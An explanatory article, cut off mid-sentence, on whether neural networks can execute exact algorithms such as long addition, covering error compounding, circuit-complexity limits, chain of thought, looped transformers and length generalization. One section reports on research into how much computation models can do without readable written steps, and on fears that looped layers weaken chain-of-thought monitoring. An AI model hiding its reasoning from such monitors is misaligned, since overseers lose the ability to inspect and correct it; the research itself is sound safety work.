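# Whether neural networks can reliably execute exact algorithms

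## What counts as executing an algorithm exactly

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that leads from any valid input to the right output. In ordinary software, a programmer writes those steps. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets by working through examples. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether training can produce a working algorithm or only a close imitation of one.

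### Long addition, and how a network meets it

Long addition is the algorithm most people know best. You write the two numbers one above the other, with units over units and tens over tens. Working from right to left, you add the two digits in each column plus any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry a 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more. For 4,786 + 2,519, the units give 6 + 9 = 15 (write 5, carry 1), the tens give 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 (write 0, carry 1), the hundreds give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 (write 3, carry 1) and the thousands give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 7,305.

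A procedure's state is whatever it must keep from one step to the next, and here that is little more than the carry. Two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 allow only 200 different columns. Anyone who handles all 200 correctly, and works through the columns in order, can add numbers of any length. Dropping the carry from the tens column above would change the answer to 7,205. Some columns are more prone to carry errors than others. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how language models add, uses the term "close carry" for a column that sums to 9 or 10, where a small mistake can create or lose a carry.

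To train a network, a developer gives it an input, compares its output with the right one, and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. An optimisation method then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many examples. The developer doesn't program in a rule for carrying digits, so if the weights come to encode one, it is because the rule lowered the loss.

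A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. GPT-5's software splits numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, as Bie and colleagues describe, so 4786 becomes 478 and 6, and the tokens don't line up with the columns used in long addition. To produce one token, the model makes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all its layers. It then adds the token to the text and runs again. Since models write numbers from left to right, they must produce the leading digit before the rest, even though it can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4,786 + 5,213 is 9,999, but 4,786 + 5,214 is 10,000.

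Chain of thought eases the difficulty by letting the model write intermediate steps as tokens, for instance one column at a time, and read them back before it answers. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to write long chains of thought.

### Exactness and accuracy

Exact execution means carrying out every step of an algorithm correctly, so that the output is right on every valid input, not just on most of those tested. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) defines this contrast by what a learner tries to minimize. The loss of a network with weights θ on input x is denoted ℓ(x, θ).

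- Statistical learning minimises the average of ℓ(x, θ) over inputs x drawn from some distribution.
- Exact learning, an idea that György and colleagues take from Dana Angluin's work of 1988, minimises the largest value of ℓ(x, θ) over all valid x.

A good score on a large random sample is sound evidence about a network's average error but very weak evidence about its worst case, because the largest error may occur on an input so rare that it barely affects the average.

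A network could add perfectly except when a carry has to travel through ten or more columns in a row. A carry passes through a column only when the two digits there sum to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. For random 20-digit numbers, the chance of ten such columns in a row is about one in a billion. The network would almost certainly get ten thousand random test sums right, but it would get 99,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, had a similar problem. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) recounts that it handled random binary arithmetic on inputs a hundred times as long as those it was trained on, but that later tests exposed failures on long carries.

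Current language models are very accurate at arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten of them 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 217, including every product. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, so they could not be identified from the output alone. By the usual statistical rule, even a perfect score on 220 random problems would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4 percent on problems of that kind, and it would not measure the error rate on other kinds.

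### Four questions that people run together

The claim that networks can or cannot add may refer to any of four things, and the answers differ.

Theorists use "expressivity" to mean whether some setting of a network's weights can execute the algorithm at all. A construction in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) implies that a network at most 130 units wide and 65 layers deep can add any two signed 64-bit integers exactly. The network grows with the length of the numbers, so each network handles only numbers of a fixed length. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) calls expressivity a precondition of trainability, but a network that can express an algorithm may still fail to learn it.

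It is much less certain that training finds those weights. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to decide which points in a graph (a set of points joined by links) are connected by some path. Two-layer models trained on random 20-point graphs did almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, they almost never got the whole graph right. The researchers proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can be given weights that handle every path of up to nine links, which is enough for these chains. The trained models had instead learned a shortcut from the random graphs, predicting a connection when both points had many links. When the researchers trained the same kind of network only on graphs with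 paths short enough for it to handle, it learned the algorithm.

*Mind The Gap* (2025) calls this discrepancy the expressivity–trainability gap, and attributes it partly to the optimisation method and partly to the poor fit between some algorithms and a given architecture. In idealised cases, however, there are proofs that networks can learn to execute an algorithm exactly. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, showed that a large enough group of infinitely wide two-layer networks learns binary addition exactly, with high probability, from examples of its local rules. For ten-bit numbers, 40 examples are enough. The result assumes infinite width, which no real network has, and training examples that are already divided into single steps.

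A model that has learned the steps may still make mistakes while carrying them out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (taking them). They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15 when it answered without written steps. The models had the plan and the knowledge, so these were failures of execution.

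A model with a code execution tool can also write a few lines of code, pass them to an ordinary interpreter, and copy out the result. Mohsenvand notes that this is exact but moves the computation outside the network. The model can still make mistakes when using the tool. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than the other models on sums of up to 100 digits, and that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its answer. This may be enough for someone who only needs correct sums, but a correct answer from an interpreter is very weak evidence of what the weights can do.

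### How small error rates compound

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with the same probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a sum with 196 columns is correct with probability 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14 percent.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the length of task at which a model still succeeds with probability *s*:

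*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For an even chance of success (*s* = 0.5), this gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent. Cutting the error rate tenfold increases the number of steps about tenfold, so an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can be large on a long task.

Very long tasks require very low error rates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For a 50% chance of finishing without an error, the error rate per move must be about ln(2) / 1,048,575, or roughly 7 in 10 million. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent on most tests, but here it gives a chance of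 success below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

What counts as a step depends on where a model is likely to make an error. For the addition errors that Bie and colleagues studied, the formula fits well when *n* counts only the close carries. About one column in five of a random sum is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has roughly twenty such steps. Treating steps as independent is also a simplification. Sinha and colleagues found that per-step accuracy falls as a run goes on, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a different curve, based on small random errors that accumulate.

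### Two positions

One view is that learned models are fundamentally heuristic. A heuristic is a rule that gives a right or nearly right answer on many inputs, with no guarantee on the rest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held this view. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, which discusses a much-disputed test of reasoning models with the Tower of Hanoi, he traces it back to his 1998 argument that networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it.

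Marcus's clearest example is multiplication. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, a model with two billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy declined as the numbers grew. A pocket calculator gets them all right with no training. Marcus concludes that the model answers by similarity to examples it has seen and never infers the algorithm from them. His remedy in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* is to combine networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on variables, as in algebra or ordinary programming. Networks would still do the work that suits them, which *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes as pattern recognition where results need not be perfect.

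The opposing view is that networks learn rigid procedures when the task and the training demand them. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks that read one cell of a grid, write a symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. The training data showed every step of sums with at most three digits, and 250 worked sums were enough for decimal addition. The networks then correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues accept that finite tests do not settle whether a network is exact, so they also extracted explicit rule tables from trained networks and proved that the tables carry out the schoolbook method. Ye and colleagues' result also supports this view, since changing only the training data moved a network from the shortcut to the algorithm.

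These findings conflict less than the rhetoric around them. Marcus's evidence comes from language models, while Papazov and colleagues worked with tiny networks that had an external grid for memory and a demonstration of every action. György and colleagues agree that today's systems are unreliable at deduction, but they blame the statistical objective in training and think exact learning is possible. The success of the small networks refutes any claim that learning from examples can never yield an algorithm, but it doesn't show what a general-purpose language model has learned.

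The positions differ in the errors they predict on longer inputs. If a model relies on heuristics, accuracy should fall as inputs leave the range of the training data, errors should cluster on particular kinds of input, and the same wrong answer should often return on a second attempt. If it follows a rigid procedure, longer inputs should not raise the error rate per step. Without noise, the procedure makes no errors at any length. With noise, it makes random errors at a constant rate per step, so the chance of a correct answer after *n* steps falls as *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. Falling accuracy therefore fits both accounts, and telling them apart requires checking which inputs fail and whether they fail again. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 40 sums totalling 26,000 columns. A random error in roughly every 9,000 columns would produce that result, and so might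 a heuristic that fails on some rare pattern of digits.

People who study AI safety care about the difference because engineers can check a rigid procedure once but can only test a heuristic on samples. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) observes that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months. A proof can cover all inputs, including those an adversary will look for. The type of error matters too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reason, the larger the share of their error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, which suggests failures more like industrial accidents than like steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Arithmetic is an easy case for guarantees, however, because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. *Towards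 Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that harm is much harder to define formally.

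## Where the steps can be carried out

A neural network can carry out an algorithm's steps within a single forward pass, by writing them out as tokens, by running the same layers several times before it answers, or by reading and writing an external memory. Theoretical results are fairly clear about what each arrangement can compute and what resources it needs, but they don't show whether a network can learn to do so through training.

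### One forward pass

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately, with all positions processed at the same time. A layer can use only what the layer below it has computed, so when each step depends on the last, the model has to carry out the steps in successive layers. A longer input gives the model more positions to process in parallel but no more layers.

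Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate a chain of at most 11,662 operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

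depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values the model keeps per token, *S* is the input length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding *d* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *d* rounds. With 60 layers, *d* = 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the input length adds only 60 to it.

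Most of those operations go into long sums, so the figure greatly overstates how many steps of an algorithm fit into a pass. Looking up a value at another position takes one round of attention, and each layer has one. If each look-up depends on the result of the previous one, a 60-layer model can make at most 60 per pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this limit formally in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. Each gate in such a circuit takes any number of bits, counts how many are 1, and outputs 1 if, for example, all of them are, or more than half. A longer input may need a wider circuit, but the number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output stays the same. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

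Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) sketch the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. It replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the pieces. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. Attention averages over many positions, so the circuit needs gates that count. The theorem lets the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length. For networks with constant precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. That limit is the class AC⁰, whose circuits have no counting gates and can't even decide whether most of a long string of bits are 1s.

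### Addition, multiplication and shuffling

Each carry in long addition can be found directly, without working through the columns from right to left. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to 9. In the earlier example, 4,786 + 2,519, the columns sum to 6, 12, 9 and 15. The tens receive a carry because the units sum to 15, the hundreds because the units sum to 15 and the tens to 9, and the thousands because the hundreds sum to 12. All the columns can be checked at once, so adding four-thousand-digit numbers takes no more stages than adding four-digit ones. However, the computation must be wider, because the number of pairs of columns to check grows with the square of the length.

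Multiplication also lies in TC⁰, but it needs the counting gates. In binary, 7 × 5 is 111 × 101, and the schoolbook method produces the rows 111 and 11100. From left to right, the columns contain 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 ones, which represent 16 + 8 + 2 × 4 + 2 + 1 = 35. A circuit can count all the columns at once and combine the counts in a fixed number of further stages.

Lack of expressive power therefore doesn't explain why transformers fail at long sums and products. The theory shows only that some fixed depth is enough, and a particular model might have fewer layers than that. But the causes usually suspected are the rules learned in training and noise in carrying them out.

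Shuffling cards differs from flipping a light switch because the order of the moves matters, not only their number. Suppose five cards lie in the order ABCDE. Move S swaps the first two cards, and move R puts the first card at the end. The sequence S, R, S gives BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. The sequence S, S, R uses the same moves but ends at BCDEA. A person can follow a list of any length by remembering which of the 120 arrangements the cards are in. Nobody has found a constant-depth threshold circuit that does this for long lists of shuffles of five objects, and most theorists believe that none exists, though this is unproven.

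The limit applies only when lists can grow without bound. Two neighbouring shuffles combine into one, so a network can merge a list in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty, which could fit into the layers of a large model. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results do not rule out success on short inputs. The limit is more serious for problems with no known shortcut like this, such as working out what follows from a long list of if–then rules.

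### RASP, a programming language for a single pass

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A program is a short list of definitions, each of which gives a value at every position of the input at once and may use earlier definitions. The language has no loops. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that C-RASP, a variant built around counting, can express exactly what transformers can when the numbers outside attention have fixed precision.

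The program below, adapted from theirs, checks that brackets match and never nest more than four deep. At each position, `opens` and `closes` are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far.

```
not_below = opens - closes >= 0
not_above = opens - closes <= 4
ok_here   = not_below and not_above
ok_so_far = ok_here at every position up to this one
balanced  = opens == closes
accept    = ok_so_far and balanced
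```

The answer is the value of `accept` at the last position. For the string `())(`, the difference between the counts is 1, 0, −1, and 0 at successive positions. The totals match at the end, but `ok_here` is false at the third bracket, so the program rejects the string. In a transformer, attention does the counting, and the small network at each position does the comparisons. The program needs two rounds of counting regardless of the string's length, one for the brackets and one to check whether `ok_here` was ever false.

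*ALTA*, a programming language, comes with a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. But training doesn't always find such a program, even when one exists.

### Written steps

When a model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. To track cards through a list of shuffles, for example, the model can write down their arrangement after each shuffle. Each pass then has to apply only one shuffle, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length.

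How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out three cases for an input of length *n*:

- With about log *n* written steps, a transformer gains very little.
- With a number of steps proportional to *n*, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Tracking the cards is a task of this kind.
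- With a number of steps polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved this in 2021 for an older two-part transformer with an unusual way of encoding positions. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the idea to the one-part design of current language models, though they assumed an idealised form of attention.

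In one construction, each token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network doesn't store the tape. To read the current cell, it adds up all the moves so far (right, right, left puts the machine one cell to the right of its start), finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that cell, and retrieves the symbol written there.

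Each written step requires one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. Each step also adds another chance of error.

### What finite precision takes away

Adding up moves requires a number that can grow. Many language models compute in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. In that format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a counter stored as a single number and increased by one each time stops at 256. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) points out that rounding can break the earlier constructions at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

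They fix this by spreading each position over many separate numbers, one per binary digit, so that every number is −1, 0 or 1. The network can then correct small errors by pushing each value back to the nearest of the three. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest run it has to handle. With finite precision, the construction is therefore no longer universal, since no single network of this kind covers runs of every length. This is a minor limitation in practice, because going from a million steps to a billion raises the logarithm only from about 20 to 30.

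Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that one fixed network with softmax, the standard form of attention, can also simulate any Turing machine. But according to Brösamle and Eckstein, the simulation takes exponentially more steps than the machine, and the precision it needs grows in proportion to the machine's running time.

Context length is another constraint, because the whole record of a run has to fit in the model's context. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a scheme in which the model periodically writes a summary of its current state and continues from the summary alone. The context then has to hold only the machine's working memory, not its history.

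They tested both schemes by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic trial and backtracking. Six-layer models without summaries, trained on runs of up to 16,384 tokens, did badly even on much shorter runs. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while using 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, as their theory suggests. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens each. If errors were independent, fewer than one in ten million tokens would have been wrong. Even so, the eight failures show that execution was not exact.

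### Loops and outside memory

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so ten repetitions give ten times the depth. With a fixed number of repetitions, the network is still limited to TC⁰. To exceed that limit, the number of repetitions must grow with the input length.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a model that repeats its layers in a loop can reproduce any deterministic computation that a model performs by writing out steps, in the same number of iterations. When iterations are few, looping can do more than writing steps, because each written step adds only one token while each pass through the loop updates every position at once. A looped model can therefore combine a thousand shuffles into one in about ten iterations.

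When a network carries out the steps internally, nobody can read the intermediate work. This became a public issue in September 2026, when Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. Companies monitor AI agents partly by reading their written steps, and safety researchers feared losing that check. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping.

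Recurrent networks, an older design, instead read the text one token at a time, updating a state after each. A state of fixed size is enough to track the cards, but processing tokens in order gives up the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network on 18 tasks of deciding whether a string obeys a rule. The recurrent networks often did better. The only tasks on which either kind stayed perfect on longer strings were ones that a finite-state machine can do and one that requires counting.

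Researchers have also set the weights of transformers by hand to make them work as computers. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), the input holds both a program and its data, and a fixed stack of layers, applied repeatedly, carries out instructions, tracks the current line and handles conditional jumps. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer from the company Percepta that executes C programs for millions of steps by generating tokens. Because its designers built the computer into the model, it shows that the architecture can execute programs but provides little evidence that a transformer could learn to do so from examples.

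With an outside memory, the network can stay small, because it only has to give the right response to each combination of state and symbol, and the memory holds everything else. The grid networks of Papazov and colleagues, which added 5,000-digit numbers, work this way. The network has to run once per action, and one wrong write can make every later step wrong. A person can check the work if the memory holds readable symbols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if it holds the network's internal numbers instead, the network's size doesn't limit how much computation can be hidden.

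### How far frontier models get without written steps

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) measured how much current models can do when they may write only the answer. The test, LatentMathBench, gives a model starting values for four variables and a list of random updates, such as b = b − d, and asks for the final value of one variable. The prompt leaves a gap after each update, where the model can work out the running value as it reads. Baert checked that the models used no reasoning tokens. A model's score is the number of updates at which it is right half the time.

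GPT-6 Astra scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as GPT-4. Some of this lead came from shortcuts, because on long but simple lists Astra could predict the result without doing every step. Baert therefore added two stricter versions, one of which consists only of swaps and so resembles the card problem. All the models scored lower on them, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three. Anthropic's models blocked the requests, so there are no results for them.

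OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If each update took a fixed number of layers, twice the depth would allow only twice as many updates. But a model that merges updates in pairs can handle twice as many with one more round of merging, and better training may also help a model use the layers it has. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Its scores give the length at which a model fails half the time, so the model is reliable only at shorter lengths.

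## Training on short examples and testing on long ones

Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. It is a common test of whether a network has learned a procedure, because many shortcuts fail on longer inputs. Researchers can run the test only if they know the length of the longest training example, so most train small models from scratch on problems they generate themselves.

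Bigger models and more data don't help much. Yang and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference. Most progress since then has come from changing how the problem is written and how the network is built.

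### Lining up the digits

If the model writes the units first, it no longer has to look ahead, and each digit of the answer depends on only two columns. In 4,786 + 2,519, the tens digits 8 and 1 sum to 9 and the answer's tens digit is 0, so the units must have carried a 1 into the tens, and the tens must carry a 1 into the hundreds. A model that has already written the tens digit can work out the carry into the hundreds without going back to the units.

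In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that standard transformers still performed poorly on addition with reversed digits, even after training on several million examples. They suspected that the models could not identify which digits belonged to the same column.

Index hints, an earlier remedy, put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column. When the digits are written units first, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, and the model can find the digits to add by matching letters. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used hints to get almost perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on up to 40 digits, though only in their best runs. The hints also double the length of the answer and the computation needed to produce it.

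Another approach is to change the position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. Most current language models use RoPE, which rotates a token's internal values by an angle that depends on its position. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that longer inputs produce rotations that did not occur in training. An alternative called ALiBi gives more weight to nearby tokens, which suits prose but makes it harder to handle a carry that starts many columns away.

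McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings encode each digit's place within its own number, so all units digits share one code, all tens digits share another, and so on. Because the codes are learned, a place never used in training would have a meaningless code. To avoid this, the researchers started the count at a random value from 1 to 100 during training, so a three-digit number might occupy places 58, 59 and 60. At test time, the count starts at 1.

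"Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings" reports on models trained for a day on a single graphics card to add numbers of at most 20 digits. The best models got up to 99 percent of 100-digit sums right and had some success up to 120 digits, six times the training length. The previous record was two and a half times. The models give each digit a learned code for its position, and training counts these codes from a random starting value. With starting values up to 100 and numbers up to 20 digits long, training covers only about 120 codes, so handling longer numbers requires training on a wider range.

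Position coupling, another method from 2024, also uses the structure of the task, giving the same position number to digits that belong together. According to Papazov and colleagues, all these transformer methods, including those that use written steps, reach two to seven times the training length. They count a length as reached if accuracy is above 95 percent, and note that accuracy drops quickly at longer lengths.

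### Repeating layers and extending the range

Running the same layers several times makes the network use the same weights at every stage, which should favour a repeatable rule rather than a collection of special cases. McLeish and colleagues tested an extreme version, with a single layer repeated 16 times. When they trained it on sums of up to 40 digits with older position encodings, it did better on longer sums than ordinary 16-layer models, despite having about a tenth as many weights. Combining loops with Abacus embeddings, and feeding the original input back in at each repetition, raised average accuracy on sums beyond the training length from 92.9 to 99.1 percent, which still leaves roughly one wrong answer in 110. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) continues work on loops at a similar scale, training on binary sums of fewer than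 20 digits and testing on up to 60.

A developer can also train a model on its own answers to progressively longer problems. For example, a model that reliably adds 20-digit numbers attempts 21-digit sums. A filter discards suspicious answers, such as those that are too short or that differ between attempts, and the model trains on the rest before moving on to 22 digits. This should help because each new length is only slightly beyond what the model already handles reliably. The filter is the weak point, since a mistake that the model makes consistently will pass a check for agreement and become training data for the next stage.

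### Turing Programs

Written steps divide a long problem into short ones, but several early studies found that training on them did little for length generalization. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, proposed a format in which each line copies the previous one with a small edit, as a Turing machine changes only one cell of its tape at a time. A simplified version for 4,786 + 2,519 looks like this:

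```
4786 + 2519   carry 0   result
478  + 251    carry 1   result 5
47   + 25     carry 1   result 05
4    + 2      carry 1   result 305
                        result 7305
```

Transformers can learn to copy text much longer than their training examples if they have a suitable position encoding. Hou and colleagues used one called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to the whole context without position information.

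A 12-layer model with 150 million weights, trained on sums of up to 50 digits, got 98 percent of 100-digit sums right. If errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in every 5,000 lines of working. Multiplying a 100-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number worked about 97 percent of the time, again after training on up to 50 digits. Models that had to give the answer directly or used other position encodings did much worse.

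To test whether the format works for algorithms in general, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained a model to predict one step of each. Training used tapes of up to 50 symbols, and the predictions remained almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long. This is weaker evidence than the addition result, because the models only had to predict a single step. The researchers acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a full run, and that accuracy on some tasks drops soon after inputs exceed the training length.

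They also proved that a RASP program can carry out such a scheme if every short sequence of tokens is unique. The program needs this condition because it copies by finding where the last few tokens appeared before and writing whatever came next. Long random numbers usually meet the condition if the sequences are long enough, but a number such as 7,777,777,777 does not. The trained models may not have this weakness, but if they do, a test on a few hundred random numbers would probably not reveal it.

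### From twice the length to a thousand times

The largest gains since 2024 have come from networks that are not standard transformers. The grid agents of Papazov and colleagues learned addition from sums of at most three digits. Successful networks then added two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s, which takes 50,070,010 actions, without an error. The agents also learned decimal multiplication from 10,000 worked examples with at most five digits per number, and the best of them correctly multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Two older kinds of recurrent network did as well on binary arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on one design.

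The same method produced a network that runs other programs. Papazov and colleagues encoded Turing machines and their inputs on the grid, then trained a network with 4,335 weights on 75 demonstrations of five machines running on inputs of at most five symbols. The trained network ran those five machines and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, also used a grid, which starts with the product of every pair of binary digits filled in. The values then move diagonally into one column, where carries pass from cell to cell, so each update depends only on neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the update from problems with two to six binary digits. It made no errors on 50 random pairs of 4,096-digit binary numbers.

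Wei trained five other networks the same way on the same grid, including transformers and Mamba, a recent recurrent design. All five learned to predict single updates perfectly, but got nothing right when repeating the updates on larger grids. According to Wei, the transformers failed because their attention spreads differently when there are more cells. Perfect per-step accuracy on short problems therefore doesn't guarantee success on long ones, since the accuracy of each step can depend on the size of the input.

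### The universal transformer for circuits

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a transformer with 280 weights that evaluates logical expressions. Each pass removes one level of nesting, and the model stops when no brackets remain. For ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the first pass evaluates both inner brackets, leaving (1 and 1), and the second pass gives 1.

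After training on expressions with one or two levels, the model made no errors on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30 levels, the longest of which had 7,441 tokens. Larger versions were equally accurate on two other tasks. A version with 924 weights did arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result, and a version with 4,416 weights did nested operations on lists, such as taking the largest number.

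The network had to learn which symbols open and close a bracket, which symbols should exchange information, and the result of each simple operation, such as "1 and 0". The designers built in the rest. A fixed mechanism keeps a running count of open brackets, selects the deepest ones, separates them so that they can't interfere with each other, and leaves everything else unchanged. Rounding keeps the learned attention and bracket-counting weights at exact whole values.

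Ito and colleagues proved that a version with weights set by hand is correct on every properly bracketed expression. The trained models learned the same bracket-counting weights but often different attention weights. To check whether the brackets alone made the task easy, the researchers trained ordinary looped transformers on the same expressions. Those that learned the first two levels of logical expressions scored 50 to 61 percent on the third, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

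This is strong evidence that training can fill in an exact procedure once the framework is in place. But the result doesn't extend to long addition, which the researchers say their design does not directly support because carries must pass along in sequence. The model also needs every bracket written out.

### Which tasks should generalize

According to the RASP-L conjecture, proposed in 2023, a transformer will generalize to longer inputs on a task if and only if a short RASP-L program solves it. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts calculations with position numbers. The intuition is that training tends to find simple solutions, and a short RASP-L program is both simple for a transformer and correct at every length.

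Huang and colleagues proved a formal version in 2025 for yes-or-no questions about strings. An idealised learner will generalize on exactly those questions that some C-RASP program can answer. However, the theorem guarantees success only once the training strings are long enough, and it doesn't specify how long they must be.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, turned this into a precise question. Suppose the right program has size at most *c*. Training strings must be long enough to rule out every wrong program of that size, so the required length is

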